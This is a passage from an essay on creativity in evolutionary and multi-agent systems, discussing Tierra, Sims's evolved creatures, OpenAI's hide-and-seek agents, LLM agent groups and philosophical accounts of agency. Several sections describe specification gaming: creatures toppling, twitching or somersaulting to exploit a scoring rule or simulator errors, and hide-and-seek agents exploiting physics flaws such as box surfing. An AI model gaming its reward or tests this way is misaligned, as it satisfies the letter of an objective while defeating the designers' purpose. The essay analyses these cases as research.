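The parasites also had value to themselves, at least in the limited sense that applies to simulated creatures, because shorter programs take less time to copy. Ray valued them as a way to study ecology experimentally. Relative to Tierra's own history, the parasites meet all three criteria.

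### Creatures that fell over

Simulated evolution can also satisfy its designer's rule in a way the designer did not want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, describes how Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks in 1994. A creature's fitness was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

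Simple arithmetic suggests why falling evolved instead of walking. If a rigid pole of height *h* topples without sliding, its centre moves *h*/2 horizontally. Averaged over ten seconds, that is a speed of *h*/20. A pole 4 units tall scores 0.2 and one 8 units tall scores 0.4, so every increase in height immediately raises the score, whereas walking requires several joints to work together. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

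Unlike the parasites, the falling creatures were scored only on their own movement and needed no neighbours, so they were an evolving population but not a multi-agent system. Any credit for creativity would go to the process of selection, though Sims's scoring rule accounts for much of the result. Falling was new compared with how earlier creatures in the run moved, but hardly new outside it, since trees also fall. Sims did not foresee it, but a careful reader of the rule might have, much as an observer could work out that a robot drawn to walls would follow them.

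Whether falling counts as valuable depends on the goal it is judged against. It was an effective way to earn fitness but useless as a way to walk. Lehman and colleagues point out that people often call lawyers creative for finding loopholes, which is a fair comparison if the goal is whatever the rule literally rewards. Sims, in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, judges by the designer's goal and presents such outtakes as "unexpected methods of cheating". They still had some value to him because they exposed a fault in his rule.

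Correcting the scoring rule does not always help. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first measured the greatest height of their centre of gravity, so some evolved into motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times better without jumping. They consisted of heavy blocks on a long pole and fell head first, swinging the foot of the pole into the air.

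Some of Sims's swimmers depended on an error in the simulated physics. The simulator approximated motion in small time steps, which worked well for ordinary movement, but these creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that the approximation errors built up and pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. A real tower would fall the same way the falling creatures did, but this twitching would not propel a swimmer through real water, so the method is valuable only inside that simulator.

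### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes by writing to mailing lists of researchers who study evolution in computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32, mostly as first-hand accounts. They use the standard definition of creativity and conclude that surprise is common in this field.

The collection is good evidence that such surprises happen. One genuine case is enough to refute the claim that a machine can never take its programmer by surprise, and with 32 cases from more than 50 researchers, it is implausible that all the researchers were careless. The collection is much weaker evidence of how often surprises happen, because nobody counted the uneventful experiments. The rate of surprises worth reporting would be one in ten if the 90 submissions came from 900 experiments, but one in a thousand if they came from 90,000.

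The selection also favours surprise. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and then picked a "greatest hits", so the surprise in the published stories shows little about evolved behaviour in general. They acknowledge that the surprise is self-reported, and suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised. They also warn that hindsight makes other people's surprise look like poor thinking.

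Some anecdotes are stronger because the researchers defined the unlikely outcome beforehand. Antoine Cully and colleagues had a program look for the fastest gait of a six-legged robot for every combination of how much time each foot spent on the ground. In one combination, no foot touched the ground, which the team thought impossible. The program found a gait in which the simulated robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The team's disbelief is self-reported, but they had defined the category before they saw the result.

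In another anecdote, small robots carrying blue lights hunted for food. Where the robots competed, the researchers expected them to stop lighting up near food, since the light would help their rivals. Some robots kept lighting up but drove behind the food, where the others could not see them. In other runs, robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, and competitors evolved to shine blue beside poison. Both behaviours depend on how other robots respond to light, so they are better examples of a creative group than anything Sims's walkers did.

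### Hide-and-seek

Learning can produce a similar race between opponents. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. An autocurriculum is a series of new tasks that competing agents create for one another as they improve.

Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Players could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned any reward. After that, each hider received 1 point per step if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Players also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play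 area, but they received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The players started with random behaviour and learned by adjusting it towards whatever earned more reward. Six strategies appeared in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get into forts | Seekers | 100 million |
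| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Box surfing" | Seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | 458 million |

These numbers are approximate. Elsewhere, Baker and colleagues report that their standard model took 132 million games to reach ramp locking. The last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing closer to 390 million.

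To surf, a seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box carries it to the fort. This works because the simulation lets players push themselves along whether or not they are on the ground.

The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage. According to Quanta Magazine, none of the first four strategies surprised them, but surfing did. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Surfing takes only a few sentences to explain once someone has seen it but, like Tierra's parasites, it was hard to think of beforehand.

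Baker and colleagues list surfing among the ways players exploited small inaccuracies in the environment. Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeats other examples from OpenAI's account: hiders who pushed ramps out of the play area by abusing the contact physics, hiders who ran away endlessly with a box, and seekers who launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. These methods are legitimate and effective if the standard of value is winning in this arena, but they are worth much less if it is learning to use tools in the real world, which was the researchers' larger aim.

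An assessor also has to specify which team a behaviour is valuable to, since the hiders lose whatever the seekers gain from surfing. The hiders responded by learning to lock the boxes, but this was only partly effective. Their reward kept falling even after they learned it, probably because one or two hiders often could not lock all the boxes in time.

### Who deserves the credit for the strategies

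Baker and colleagues varied the game and counted how many of the six stages appeared. In these four versions, the number and shape of the boxes and everyone's starting positions remained random:

| Players per team | Walls | Stages reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Random | 6 |
| 1 | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | None | 4 |
| 1 | None | 2 |

With random walls, one hider and one seeker produced the whole sequence, so teamwork was not essential. Teams did help in other ways; for example, three hiders locked 36 per cent more boxes than one. Removing the walls cut the sequence short for both team sizes, so some of the credit belongs to the designers, who chose to vary the arena so much.

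Competition seems to matter more than teamwork. Baker and colleagues also trained agents without any game, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely encountered. This is close to rewarding novelty, and the choice of descriptor mattered again. A single agent moved boxes most when the record of past situations contained only the boxes' positions, and agents moved them far less when the record covered everything they could observe. OpenAI describes the way agents trained this way handled objects as seemingly undirected, while the hide-and-seek players built shelters. The comparison is partly a matter of impression, but it suggests that opponents added something that a reward for novelty alone did not.

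The strongest candidate for creativity is a less famous result from the same paper. In a variant of the game, seekers scored by collecting 50 pieces of food, and hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Only the hiders could move during the first half. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with long boxes. Two hiders pushed the seekers while a third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and helped enclose them without blocking the other hiders' way out.

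This strategy was new compared with the main game, contradicted an expectation that the researchers could state exactly, and was very effective. It did not rely on an obvious flaw in the physics, since the rules ordinarily allowed agents to push opponents. The researchers reported their expectation only afterwards, which is weaker evidence than a written forecast, but a large fort and a small prison are different enough that they are unlikely to have confused the two in hindsight.

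The skills did not transfer well, so the strategies' value was largely confined to the game. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek players on five other tasks and compared them with agents starting from scratch and with agents trained to seek unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek players did slightly better than both on three tasks. But when they had to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built forts in millions of games. Baker and colleagues also accept that a seventh stage would probably not emerge in this arena.

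### Fujimoto's recipe

Fujimoto (2021), in *How Can Creativity Occur in Multi-Agent Systems?*, proposes criteria for creativity in groups of learning agents. He wrote partly for artists, and his main example is *Agence*, an interactive film in which small creatures must coordinate to avoid falling off their planet. Its makers had hoped to rely on learning, but training stalled and they replaced some of it with fixed behaviours. Fujimoto recommends four ingredients:

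- Individual exploration: each agent tries many different actions before it settles on any.
- Group diversity: training rewards the agents for behaving differently from one another.
- Human imitation: the agents learn from demonstrations, which gives the artist some control.
- Cooperation: training methods help the agents work together, and show when they are likely to turn on each other.

He suggests combining them in three steps. The agents first explore and diversify without knowing the reward, then learn to maximise the group's reward, and finally learn from human examples.

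These criteria are advice on how to encourage creative behaviour, not a way to recognise it. For example, Fujimoto measures exploration by entropy, which is highest when an agent chooses every action equally often. An agent that picks among four moves at random therefore has the maximum entropy of 2 bits per step, although its path has no pattern. A group could meet all the criteria and still behave in ways that viewers found dull or had seen before.

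The ingredients do not seem necessary either. The hide-and-seek players never saw a human demonstration, and in the main experiments they all used the same learned policy, so they differed only in what each could observe and remember. Giving each player a separate policy also led to six stages but took more training.

Fujimoto did not test his strategy. Researchers could do so by training several groups with the full strategy and several with one component missing, then having people who don't know which is which judge the results for novelty, surprise and value.

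His list also leaves out who meets whom, which seems to have mattered in the more recent simulations by Motz (2025) and by Nomura and Horii (2026). An artist who wants variety should probably plan which agents meet as well as how they differ.

### Groups of language models

A Tierra program has 80 instructions that anyone can read. An agent built on a language model relies on billions of numbers learned from human writing, and nobody can tell by reading them whether a pattern in the group's behaviour was already present in each member. This makes it much harder to establish whether the behaviour is emergent and how much credit the group deserves.

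*Creativity in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys groups of LLM agents and concludes that they produce more novel and better work than single models. In HoLLMwood, a system for writing screenplays, one agent drafts, another edits and others improvise dialogue as the characters. They repeat this until they agree or reach a limit, and their characters and plots are richer than a single model's. DesignGPT gives agents jobs in an imaginary design firm, such as product manager and materials expert. Its proposals were more complete, novel and practical than those of tools that answer in one step.

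These comparisons show that the whole procedure helps, but not that interaction is the reason, because a group that revises its work also makes more attempts than a model that answers once. If one attempt in ten is good and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts is good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, even if no agent reads another's work.

A fair experiment would give a single model as many attempts as the group and use the same judge to pick the best answer. Linkola and colleagues did something similar with spirographs, when they kept total memory and search capacity equal for societies of every size. For language models, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

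| Set-up | Briefs out of 100 with a novel and useful answer |
| --- | --- |
| One model, 1 attempt | 10 |
| One model, 20 separate attempts | 50 |
| One model, 20 attempts, revising its own work | 57 |
| Five agents with different roles, 20 attempts in total, revising one another's work | 60 |

The separate attempts score below 88 here because they resemble one another and the judge misses some good answers. The group seems to add 50 successes over a single attempt, but it adds only 3 over a model that revises its own work, and those 3 might come from the roles, which a designer wrote.

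Interaction could plausibly matter more than this. Franceschelli and Musolesi report a strong correlation between how creative a prompt is and how creative the output is, and say that output tends to become generic without a specific prompt. In a group, each agent's answer becomes part of the next agent's prompt, so an odd remark from an editor agent could lead a writer agent to produce something that the original request would not have. But interaction can also reduce variety. Lin and colleagues cite a study of people and AI working on a shared canvas, in which too many AI suggestions flattened the discussion and made the results more alike.

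The reference set should be the same model's solitary answers, so that the effect of interaction can be separated from that of training. Suppose 100 groups make 20 attempts each, and one kind of plot appears in 30 of the groups. If the model alone produces that plot in only 1 of 2,000 attempts, interaction has made it far more likely. If the plot appears in several hundred of the solitary attempts, training had already made it common, and interaction contributed little.

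A trained model can produce something new without a group. Franceschelli and Musolesi give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics from a pattern in simpler expressions. In Tierra, by contrast, a parasite without neighbours leaves no offspring. Many of the systems in Lin and colleagues' survey also include people, who contribute their own ideas. In one brainstorming study, participants working with a model had more varied ideas, but the top-rated ideas tended to come from humans.

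### The verdicts

With the choices stated, the judgements are as follows:

| Behaviour | Candidate for credit | Reference set | Observer | Standard of value | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parasites in Tierra | The evolving population | Earlier programs in Tierra | Ray in 1990 | Leaving more copies | Meets all three criteria |
| Sims's falling creatures | Selection under Sims's rule | Earlier creatures in the run | Sims | Speed as the rule measured it | New and effective, but only mildly surprising |
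| Box surfing | The competing teams | Earlier strategies in the game | The designers | The seekers' reward | Meets all three criteria, with help from a flaw |
| Trapping the seekers | The hiders, trained against seekers | Strategies in the main game | The designers | The hiders' reward | The strongest case |
| Screenplays and designs by language-model groups | The group | Equal numbers of solitary attempts | Readers and users | Quality and usefulness | Valuable, but the group's own contribution is uncertain |

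Changing a single entry can reverse a verdict. If the standard for the falling creatures is walking, they fail on value. If a parasitologist compares Tierra with living things, its parasitism is not new. The computer scientist Wojciech Jaśkowski compared hide-and-seek with earlier programs that had mastered complex video games, and asked Quanta Magazine, "does it surprise us after Dota and StarCraft?" A particular trick surprised the designers, while Jaśkowski was asking whether it is still surprising that trained players find tricks at all.

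## Whether creativity requires an agent with intentions

The hiders who walled in the seekers did something new, surprising and effective, but nobody has shown that they planned it. If they did not plan it, the intentional agency condition implies that they were not creative.

Pearson and colleagues take the intention condition to require goals that an agent consciously represents and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates whether a creative process must express its creator's agency from whether the creator must exercise that agency intentionally. Some roboticists hold that creativity requires agency but not intentions.

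### Spilled paint, snowflakes and sunsets

The philosopher Berys Gaut imagines someone accidentally knocking over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. The painting is new, surprising and valuable, but Gaut thinks the person was not creative, because it was made by pure luck. In *Philosophising About Creativity*, Gaut and Kieran (2018) add the case of a child who spills paint on a newspaper, where the words still legible form a beautiful poem. If these judgements are right, novelty, surprise and value are not enough for creativity.

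A snowflake can be intricate and unlike any other, but few people would call the cloud that formed it creative. Gaut says that an oyster that makes a pearl and a tree that grows an elegant canopy aren't creative either, because neither is an agent. In *Attributing Creativity*, Paul and Stokes think that calling a sunset creative would seem like nonsense. They find it equally odd to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but that nobody is responsible for it.

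Their explanation is that "creative" is a term of praise. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. To call something creative is to praise it, or to praise someone for it.
2. Praise is appropriate only where somebody is responsible.
3. Only an agent who acts intentionally is responsible in this way.
4. So only such agents, and what they produce, can be creative.

The fact that we praise people for being creative does not show that creativity requires an agent with intentions. We also praise weightlifters for being strong, but a crane is strong without deserving any praise. Much of the dispute is about whether "creative" works more like "strong" or more like "brave". If it works like "strong", a swarm could be creative even if it made no sense to praise it. Defenders of the intention requirement have to say that it works more like "brave", which nobody would literally apply to a crane.

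One of Paul and Stokes's two further arguments concerns how people justify calling something creative. They imagine Maggie, who says that a Jackson Pollock painting is creative. When her friend Phil asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock dripped and threw the paint, what he was trying to express and which traditions he was leaving behind. So even a judgement about a painting includes an assumption about how someone made it. In a blind test, viewers who rate an unlabelled film of a flock as creative may be assuming that an animator planned it, and might withdraw the rating if they learned otherwise.

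The other argument is a thought experiment. In one imaginary world, beautiful objects and useful tools appear when needed. In another, the inhabitants make them by instinct, as easily as we breathe. Paul and Stokes think neither world contains any creativity. The second world is more relevant here because a flock of boids is rather like its inhabitants. But these inhabitants also work without effort or failed attempts. Suppose they instead produced thousands of variations, discarded most of them and built on the rest, still without intending anything. This is roughly how evolution works, and it is much less obvious that such a world would be uncreative.

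Paul and Stokes themselves say that none of their arguments is conclusive alone, though they think the arguments make a strong case together.

### Checking a swarm for flair

Gaut calls the quality that the spilled paint lacks "flair". Helliwell's *Can AI Create with flair?* breaks flair down into four requirements, each of which Gaut introduced to exclude a particular case. The table applies them to three of the systems described earlier.

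| Part of flair | Case it excludes | Boids | Moura's painting robots | Hiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A relevant purpose | A lucky spill | No goal for the flock | No goal for the picture | Behaviour shaped by reward |
| Understanding or skill | Mechanical search | Nothing learned | Nothing learned | Learned skill, but doubtful understanding |
| Judgement in applying rules | Painting by numbers | Rules fix every move | Rules and random numbers fix every mark | No written rule prescribes the trap |
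| Ability to evaluate the task in progress | A chimpanzee that paints until its trainer removes the picture | None | They stop at a certain density of colour | Scored by the game |

Whether emergent behaviour meets the purpose requirement depends on whether the requirement only rules out accidents or demands an actual purpose. Helliwell points out that a process can be non-accidental without being purposeful. A flock's splitting around a column is not a lucky accident, since it happens whenever the flock meets a column in the same way, but neither the boids nor the flock had splitting as a purpose. The hiders come closer to having a purpose, because training kept the behaviour that helped them hide. Defenders of the requirement can still say that this purpose belongs to whoever chose the reward.

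For the second requirement, Gaut sometimes asks for understanding or skill, and sometimes mentions only understanding. He describes a skill as a kind of accomplishment that not everyone has and that one can learn and practise. Helliwell argues that image generators that learn from data can meet this description, and the hiders, who learned to build forts by playing, seem to meet it too. It is less clear whether they understood anything, because this experience didn't help them build a different kind of shelter.

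Gaut's example for excluding mechanical search is not very clear. Charles Goodyear mixed raw rubber with one material after another until he discovered vulcanisation, and Gaut denies that this was creative. Helliwell replies that Goodyear had no system and that the breakthrough came when he dropped a mixture on a hot surface, so luck already explains why the discovery was not creative. Someone who searched systematically would need some understanding of the options, or at least of what would count as success.

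The boids most clearly fail Gaut's requirement of judgement, because Reynolds's rules leave them nothing to decide. Gaut excludes only rules of this kind, so a poet who works within a strict form can still be creative. In the hide-and-seek simulation, by contrast, nobody wrote a rule telling the hiders to push the seekers into a corner, although a critic could describe the trained policy as a very long rule.

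Under the fourth requirement, Moura's robots oddly do better than the chimpanzee at finishing, but only because Moura designed them to stop reacting when the canvas is full enough. Saunders and Gero's curious agents do better still, because each rates its own image before deciding whether to send it to others. None of the systems in the table does anything comparable.

Gaut's account also describes a single creator, but several agents may share the work. For example, no single hider set the trap. A film crew divides its work too, but each member usually knows what the others are trying to make. In a swarm, some agents could have the skill and others could do the evaluating, without any agent having flair. Gaut's defenders would have to say whether the group can be the creator in that case.

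### Currie and Turner on evolution

Currie and Turner (2023) argue in *Creativity Without Agency* that evolution was literally creative in producing the skulls of ceratopsids, a group of horned dinosaurs, although it had no intentions. The skulls shared one template, with a horn on the nose, sometimes two on the brow, and a frill at the back. Evolution produced a wide range of variations on it, from *Triceratops* to the stubby-horned *Regaliceratops*.

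Currie and Turner ask what we would lose if we dropped the requirement of intentions, and they answer with a distinction from Gaut. Gaut holds that imagination is a vehicle of creativity, something people often use in being creative, rather than its source, without which there would be no creativity. Currie and Turner say the same about what Gaut calls flair, which includes having goals and understanding. For example, the Swiss engineer Georges de Mestral became curious in 1941 about how burrs clung to his trousers, and after about eight years of work he had made the first Velcro. He needed goals and understanding to get there, such as when he replaced cotton with longer-lasting nylon, but it doesn't follow that every creative process needs them.

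In place of Gaut's flair they propose an evolutionary counterpart, with four features:

- It combines, explores and transforms, as in Boden's three types of creativity.
- It is sensitive to context.
- It is spontaneous, in the sense that its results are hard to predict.
- Its results prompt people to ask how they came about.

One objection is that mutation is as blind as spilled paint. Currie and Turner reply that evolution also involves selection. Selection keeps the variants that suit the environment, and later variants build on them, whereas nothing in the studio keeps good splashes and discards bad ones.

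Three of the four features are easy to satisfy. A thunderstorm is sensitive to its surroundings, hard to predict and much studied. The fourth, the requirement to combine, explore and transform, is harder to meet. Tierra meets it fairly clearly, since its programs vary and the successful variants become the starting point for new ones. A flock with fixed rules retains nothing from one run to the next, so only the person who keeps starting new runs could be said to explore the possible flocks.

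Currie and Turner are happy not to praise evolution, which has "nowhere to pin medals of praise". They think that surprise, curiosity and aesthetic appreciation make up most of what we value in creativity, and that none of these requires praise. They also consider recognising two concepts of creativity, one that requires intentions and one that doesn't. They slightly prefer a single concept, because it would explain what evolution and inventors have in common, but admit that the choice is partly a matter of taste.

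In their other argument, they start with products that merit aesthetic engagement, rather than first identifying creative processes and then calling their products creative. Aesthetic engagement includes perceiving, appreciating and imagining, as well as judging something beautiful. They consider a process creative if it leads to products that merit this engagement and if learning about the process deepens it. Moura's canvases could qualify, because they may become more interesting when viewers learn how the robots made them.

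This account risks counting nearly everything as creative. Currie and Turner discuss a beautiful grassy volcanic crater in New Mexico and a mud puddle that could reward attention in the right context. They reply that people give dinosaur skulls and gemstones a kind of attention they rarely give puddles. They also suggest that this permissive result may be right, and that the geological processes behind gemstones could be creative. A third possibility is to count only engagement that makes us wonder about a process and discover something like flair in it.

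They accept that spilling the paint was also a creative process if the painting is good enough, but say that nobody deserves praise for it. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement about learning. Many people would find the painting less interesting on hearing that someone had tripped, in which case the spill would fail their test. Pearson and colleagues reject the approach because most people think it matters how a thing came about, at least when deciding whether an agent was creative.

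### Creativity as an ability

Pearson and colleagues try to explain why the spill does not count as creative without appealing to intentions. They build on an analogy from Peter Langland-Hassan. If someone strums a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise, even if the player was not thinking about harmony. Langland-Hassan suggests that experience tunes a songwriter, and training tunes a neural network, in much the same way.

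However, a single good result does not show that a system has been tuned, and a well-tuned system might produce the same thing every time. Pearson and colleagues therefore define creativity as an ability. A creative agent is organised so that, given the chance, it can repeatedly produce new and valuable things in a way that is not merely random. They use "agent" for any goal-directed system, conscious or not.

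Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so we have to infer it. Repeated success is good evidence, and they would call a black box creative if it kept producing masterpieces, even if it could not explain itself. Other evidence includes adapting to obstacles, being unpredictable without being random, and having been designed to produce new and valuable things. A stated intention is also evidence, because luck is a much less likely explanation when someone does what they said they would do. Being able to explain afterwards how and why they did it is similar evidence.

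Intentions matter on this account, but no single piece of evidence is essential. This helps when judging one-off works. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but writing it took many smaller creative feats, and documents show that she planned it carefully. Pearson and colleagues conclude that she could almost certainly have written more.

They keep a weaker link between creativity and praise. Calling something creative expresses approval of its ability, and this approval becomes praise when the creator is a person. Calling a machine creative still expresses approval, but implies nothing about what the machine deserves.

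### The evidence from word use

Pearson and colleagues also argue that theories of creativity should roughly fit how people use the word. They counted the phrase "creative AI" in Google's collection of digitised books from 1900 to 2022 and in a collection of online news from 2010 to 2022, and compared it with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer". Use of "creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017, and it also rises in the news.

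This is weak evidence that people consider AI creative. Pearson and colleagues admit that some of the sentences may deny that AI is creative, or only report the debate. "Creative AI" can also mean AI for creative work, just as "medical AI" means AI for medicine. People were also writing far more about AI in general. If mentions of AI rose from 10,000 to 100,000 while mentions of "creative AI" rose from 20 to 200, the phrase would be ten times as common, but its share of AI mentions would still be 0.2 per cent. The news figures are absolute counts, so growth in the collection could also inflate them.

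The dates are also a problem. The settings listed for the book search average each year with up to three years on either side, so a rise that began in 2020 could appear as early as 2017. Both series stop in 2022, and ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year, so the counts cover almost no usage from the period after most people began talking to such systems. A better study would sample sentences from each year and have readers record whether the writer attributes creativity to a system, denies it or only names a type of software.

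Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, expect readers who admire a set of images to hesitate once they learn that a program made them. Pearson and colleagues cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to rise together. Defenders of the condition can take this as support, but it fits the ability account equally well, because people who see signs of agency would also have more evidence of ability.

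Several philosophers call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions, so they can't all be making the simple mistake of imagining a mind behind the images. But the disagreement of a few experts shows only that not everyone includes intentions in the meaning of "creative", and creativity may still require them.

### Agency without intentions

The thin autonomy that Bird and Stokes required of the Drawbots is a middle position. They called it "no strings attached" agency and said that it needs no intentions, deliberation or cognition. A remote-controlled robot lacks it, while many evolved robots have it. (The Stokes in both partnerships is the philosopher Dustin Stokes. With Bird he was looking for the least that creativity might need, and with Paul he was analysing what people mean by the word.)

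This gives a sensible answer for the boids when the animator moves their target around, because the animator's control is then obvious. The answer is less clear when they fly freely. Nobody imposes a particular path, but Reynolds wrote the rules that produce it, so Lovelace's objection to the Analytical Engine arises again. The evolved Drawbots are somewhat freer, because nobody chose the connection strengths in their networks. It seems best to treat this kind of agency as a matter of degree. Brown and colleagues concede that this notion of agency may be too thin.

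In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton require more than this, but not a human mind. They imagine questioning The Painting Fool, Colton's painting software, if it had to answer truthfully. Asked why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it could say that it had read a newspaper article and used this to simulate a mood. Asked why it read the article, it would say that its programmer told it to, in order to give its work an interesting story and make the program seem more creative. None of these answers identifies a goal of the program's own.

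Curiosity alone would not be enough to give an agent intentions of its own. Guckelsberger and colleagues discuss Curious Whispers, a group of simple robots that make tunes and listen for ones that are neither too familiar nor too strange. Each robot's preferences depend on its own experience, but nothing happens to it if it hears only dull tunes, so the reason it should prefer moderately new ones still has to come from its designers.

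Living things are different because they can cease to exist. A cell must keep rebuilding itself, so some changes are good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else thinks of them. Guckelsberger and colleagues adopt two conditions from Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke's work on artificial agents:

- Constitutive autonomy: the system produces and maintains its own identity, as a cell does when it rebuilds the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
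- Adaptivity: the system detects when it is heading towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to slow or reverse the change.

A system that meets both conditions must sometimes respond to a threat it has never faced, or respond to a familiar one in a new way. If the response helps preserve the system, the behaviour is new and has value to the system. Guckelsberger and colleagues call this adaptive creativity. They think it occurs in every living thing, and that people often overlook it because other creatures' bodies and needs are so different from ours.

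Suppose each boid has a battery that starts at 100 units and loses one unit a step, and the boid stops when the battery reaches zero. If a boid with 20 units left turns towards a charger, it has something like adaptivity. But it still lacks constitutive autonomy, because it doesn't build or repair itself and the designer could remove the battery rule without otherwise changing it. A Tierra program is in a similar position, because it copies itself and Tierra may delete it, but it does nothing to keep its own code intact. None of the swarms in the earlier sections clearly meets both conditions.

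The model therefore includes bacteria and excludes most existing software, which is almost the reverse of how people usually apply the word. It also explains little about ordinary artistic choices, since a painter's preference for blue over green rarely affects whether the painter survives. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest that richer goals could grow out of self-maintenance, but leave this for later work, and they warn that their two conditions may not be sufficient for intentional agency. They do offer a way for a goal to belong to a system without the system being conscious of it.

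### Rerunning the system to separate luck from ability

If creativity is an ability, one impressive run is not enough to establish it, but a simulated swarm is easy to run again. Pearson and colleagues do not set out an experiment, though their account suggests one:

1. Before looking at any new runs, decide what will count as new and what will count as valuable.
2. Run the system many times from the same set-up with different random numbers.
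3. Run it many more times in altered circumstances, for example with the walls moved, one agent missing or objects of a different shape.
4. Do the same with a control whose agents act at random.
5. Count the runs that are both new and valuable. Add each success to the reference set, so that a repeat no longer counts as new.

The control provides the rate of lucky successes. Suppose this is 1 in 100, and that two swarms give these invented results:

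| | Valuable runs, same set-up | Valuable runs, altered set-ups | Different kinds among the altered runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm A | 95 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1 |
| Swarm B | 70 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 12 |

Swarm A is more reliable in the original set-up, but it has only one solution, which depends on that set-up. Luck alone would produce at least four successes in 100 runs about 2 per cent of the time, so Swarm A's results in the altered set-ups are not much evidence of ability. Swarm B succeeds less often at first but keeps finding different solutions, as the ability account requires.

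Repeated success can quickly make luck an unlikely explanation. Suppose that an able system succeeds half the time and a merely lucky one 1 time in 100. Each independent success then multiplies the odds in favour of ability by 50. An observer who starts at 1,000 to 1 against ability would be at 20 to 1 against after one success, 2.5 to 1 in favour after two, and 125 to 1 in favour after three. If the observer had started at even odds, perhaps because the creator announced a detailed plan, one success would bring them to 50 to 1 in favour. One way to make sense of the claim that intentions are evidence is that a plan can partly substitute for repeated trials.

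A well-chosen alteration would show what the behaviour depends on. Some of Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulated physics, so shortening the simulator's time steps would probably affect them, but moving a wall would not. Box surfing might disappear if players could push themselves along only while standing on the ground. It would be unfair to count failures against the system if the alteration made the task impossible.

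The test also measures different things depending on what we rerun. Putting the trained hiders into new arenas without further learning would test the hiders, while training new players from scratch would test the training process. If those new players kept inventing different traps, only the process would deserve the credit. Tierra has passed a modest version of this second test, since parasites typically appear early in a run. However, if all the runs were in one reference set, most later parasites would be repeats.

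A low success rate does not rule out creativity. Gaut and Kieran note a tension between expecting creative people to be reliable and admiring them for attempting difficult things. People who work at the edge of their abilities often fail. Comparing the success rate with chance is therefore more informative than the rate alone. Five successes in 100 runs would be remarkable if random agents succeeded once in 10,000, while 55 in 100 would mean very little if random agents managed 50.

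### What defenders of the condition would answer

Defenders of the intention requirement could point to the snowflakes. Clouds produce intricate new crystals year after year in a wide range of conditions, so they might pass the rerun test as well as Swarm B does. If the test counts snow as creative, it separates ability from luck but does not identify creativity. One reply is that a coarser behaviour descriptor would treat nearly all snowflakes as the same kind of thing, a small six-sided crystal. Pearson and colleagues could add that a cloud has no goal, but defenders will then ask what a goal is, if not an intention. The hiders' reward and a cell's self-maintenance are possible answers, but both need defending. Pearson and colleagues also want their account to cover evolution, which has no goal in the ordinary sense either.

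Defenders can also argue that the test is too strict. Gaut and Kieran observe that someone may act creatively out of character, and that one such act probably doesn't make them a creative person. Suppose a dull chess player deliberately works out one brilliant sacrifice and never manages anything like it again. The move seems creative, even though the player has no reliable ability to find such moves. The natural explanation is that the player understood the position and meant to exploit it. Pearson and colleagues would have to find smaller successes within the player's reasoning, as they did with Brontë's novel, but this is harder when the whole performance lasted ten minutes.

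Defenders of the agency requirement also reject approval as a substitute for praise. We approve of fertile soil because it reliably produces good things, but we don't call it creative. On their view, Pearson and colleagues have described something closer to productiveness. In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, Brainard requires both agency and curiosity (a motivation to pursue knowledge or similar goods) and argues that current AI models have neither. The hide-and-seek players would presumably fail the curiosity requirement too, since the main experiment rewarded them only for hiding or finding.

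The best reply to the defenders is that human creativity often involves much less planning than their examples suggest. Someone may be doodling with no goal when a promising shape appears. Philosophers have long pointed out that artists often can't say what they are making until they have made it. Defenders can accept this, because an intention need not describe the finished work. The doodler notices the shape, decides it is worth keeping and develops it on purpose. Gaut also allows creators to use luck, and describes serendipity as "the skilful use of chance". Someone who spilled the paint, liked one corner of the result and worked it into a picture could therefore be creative.

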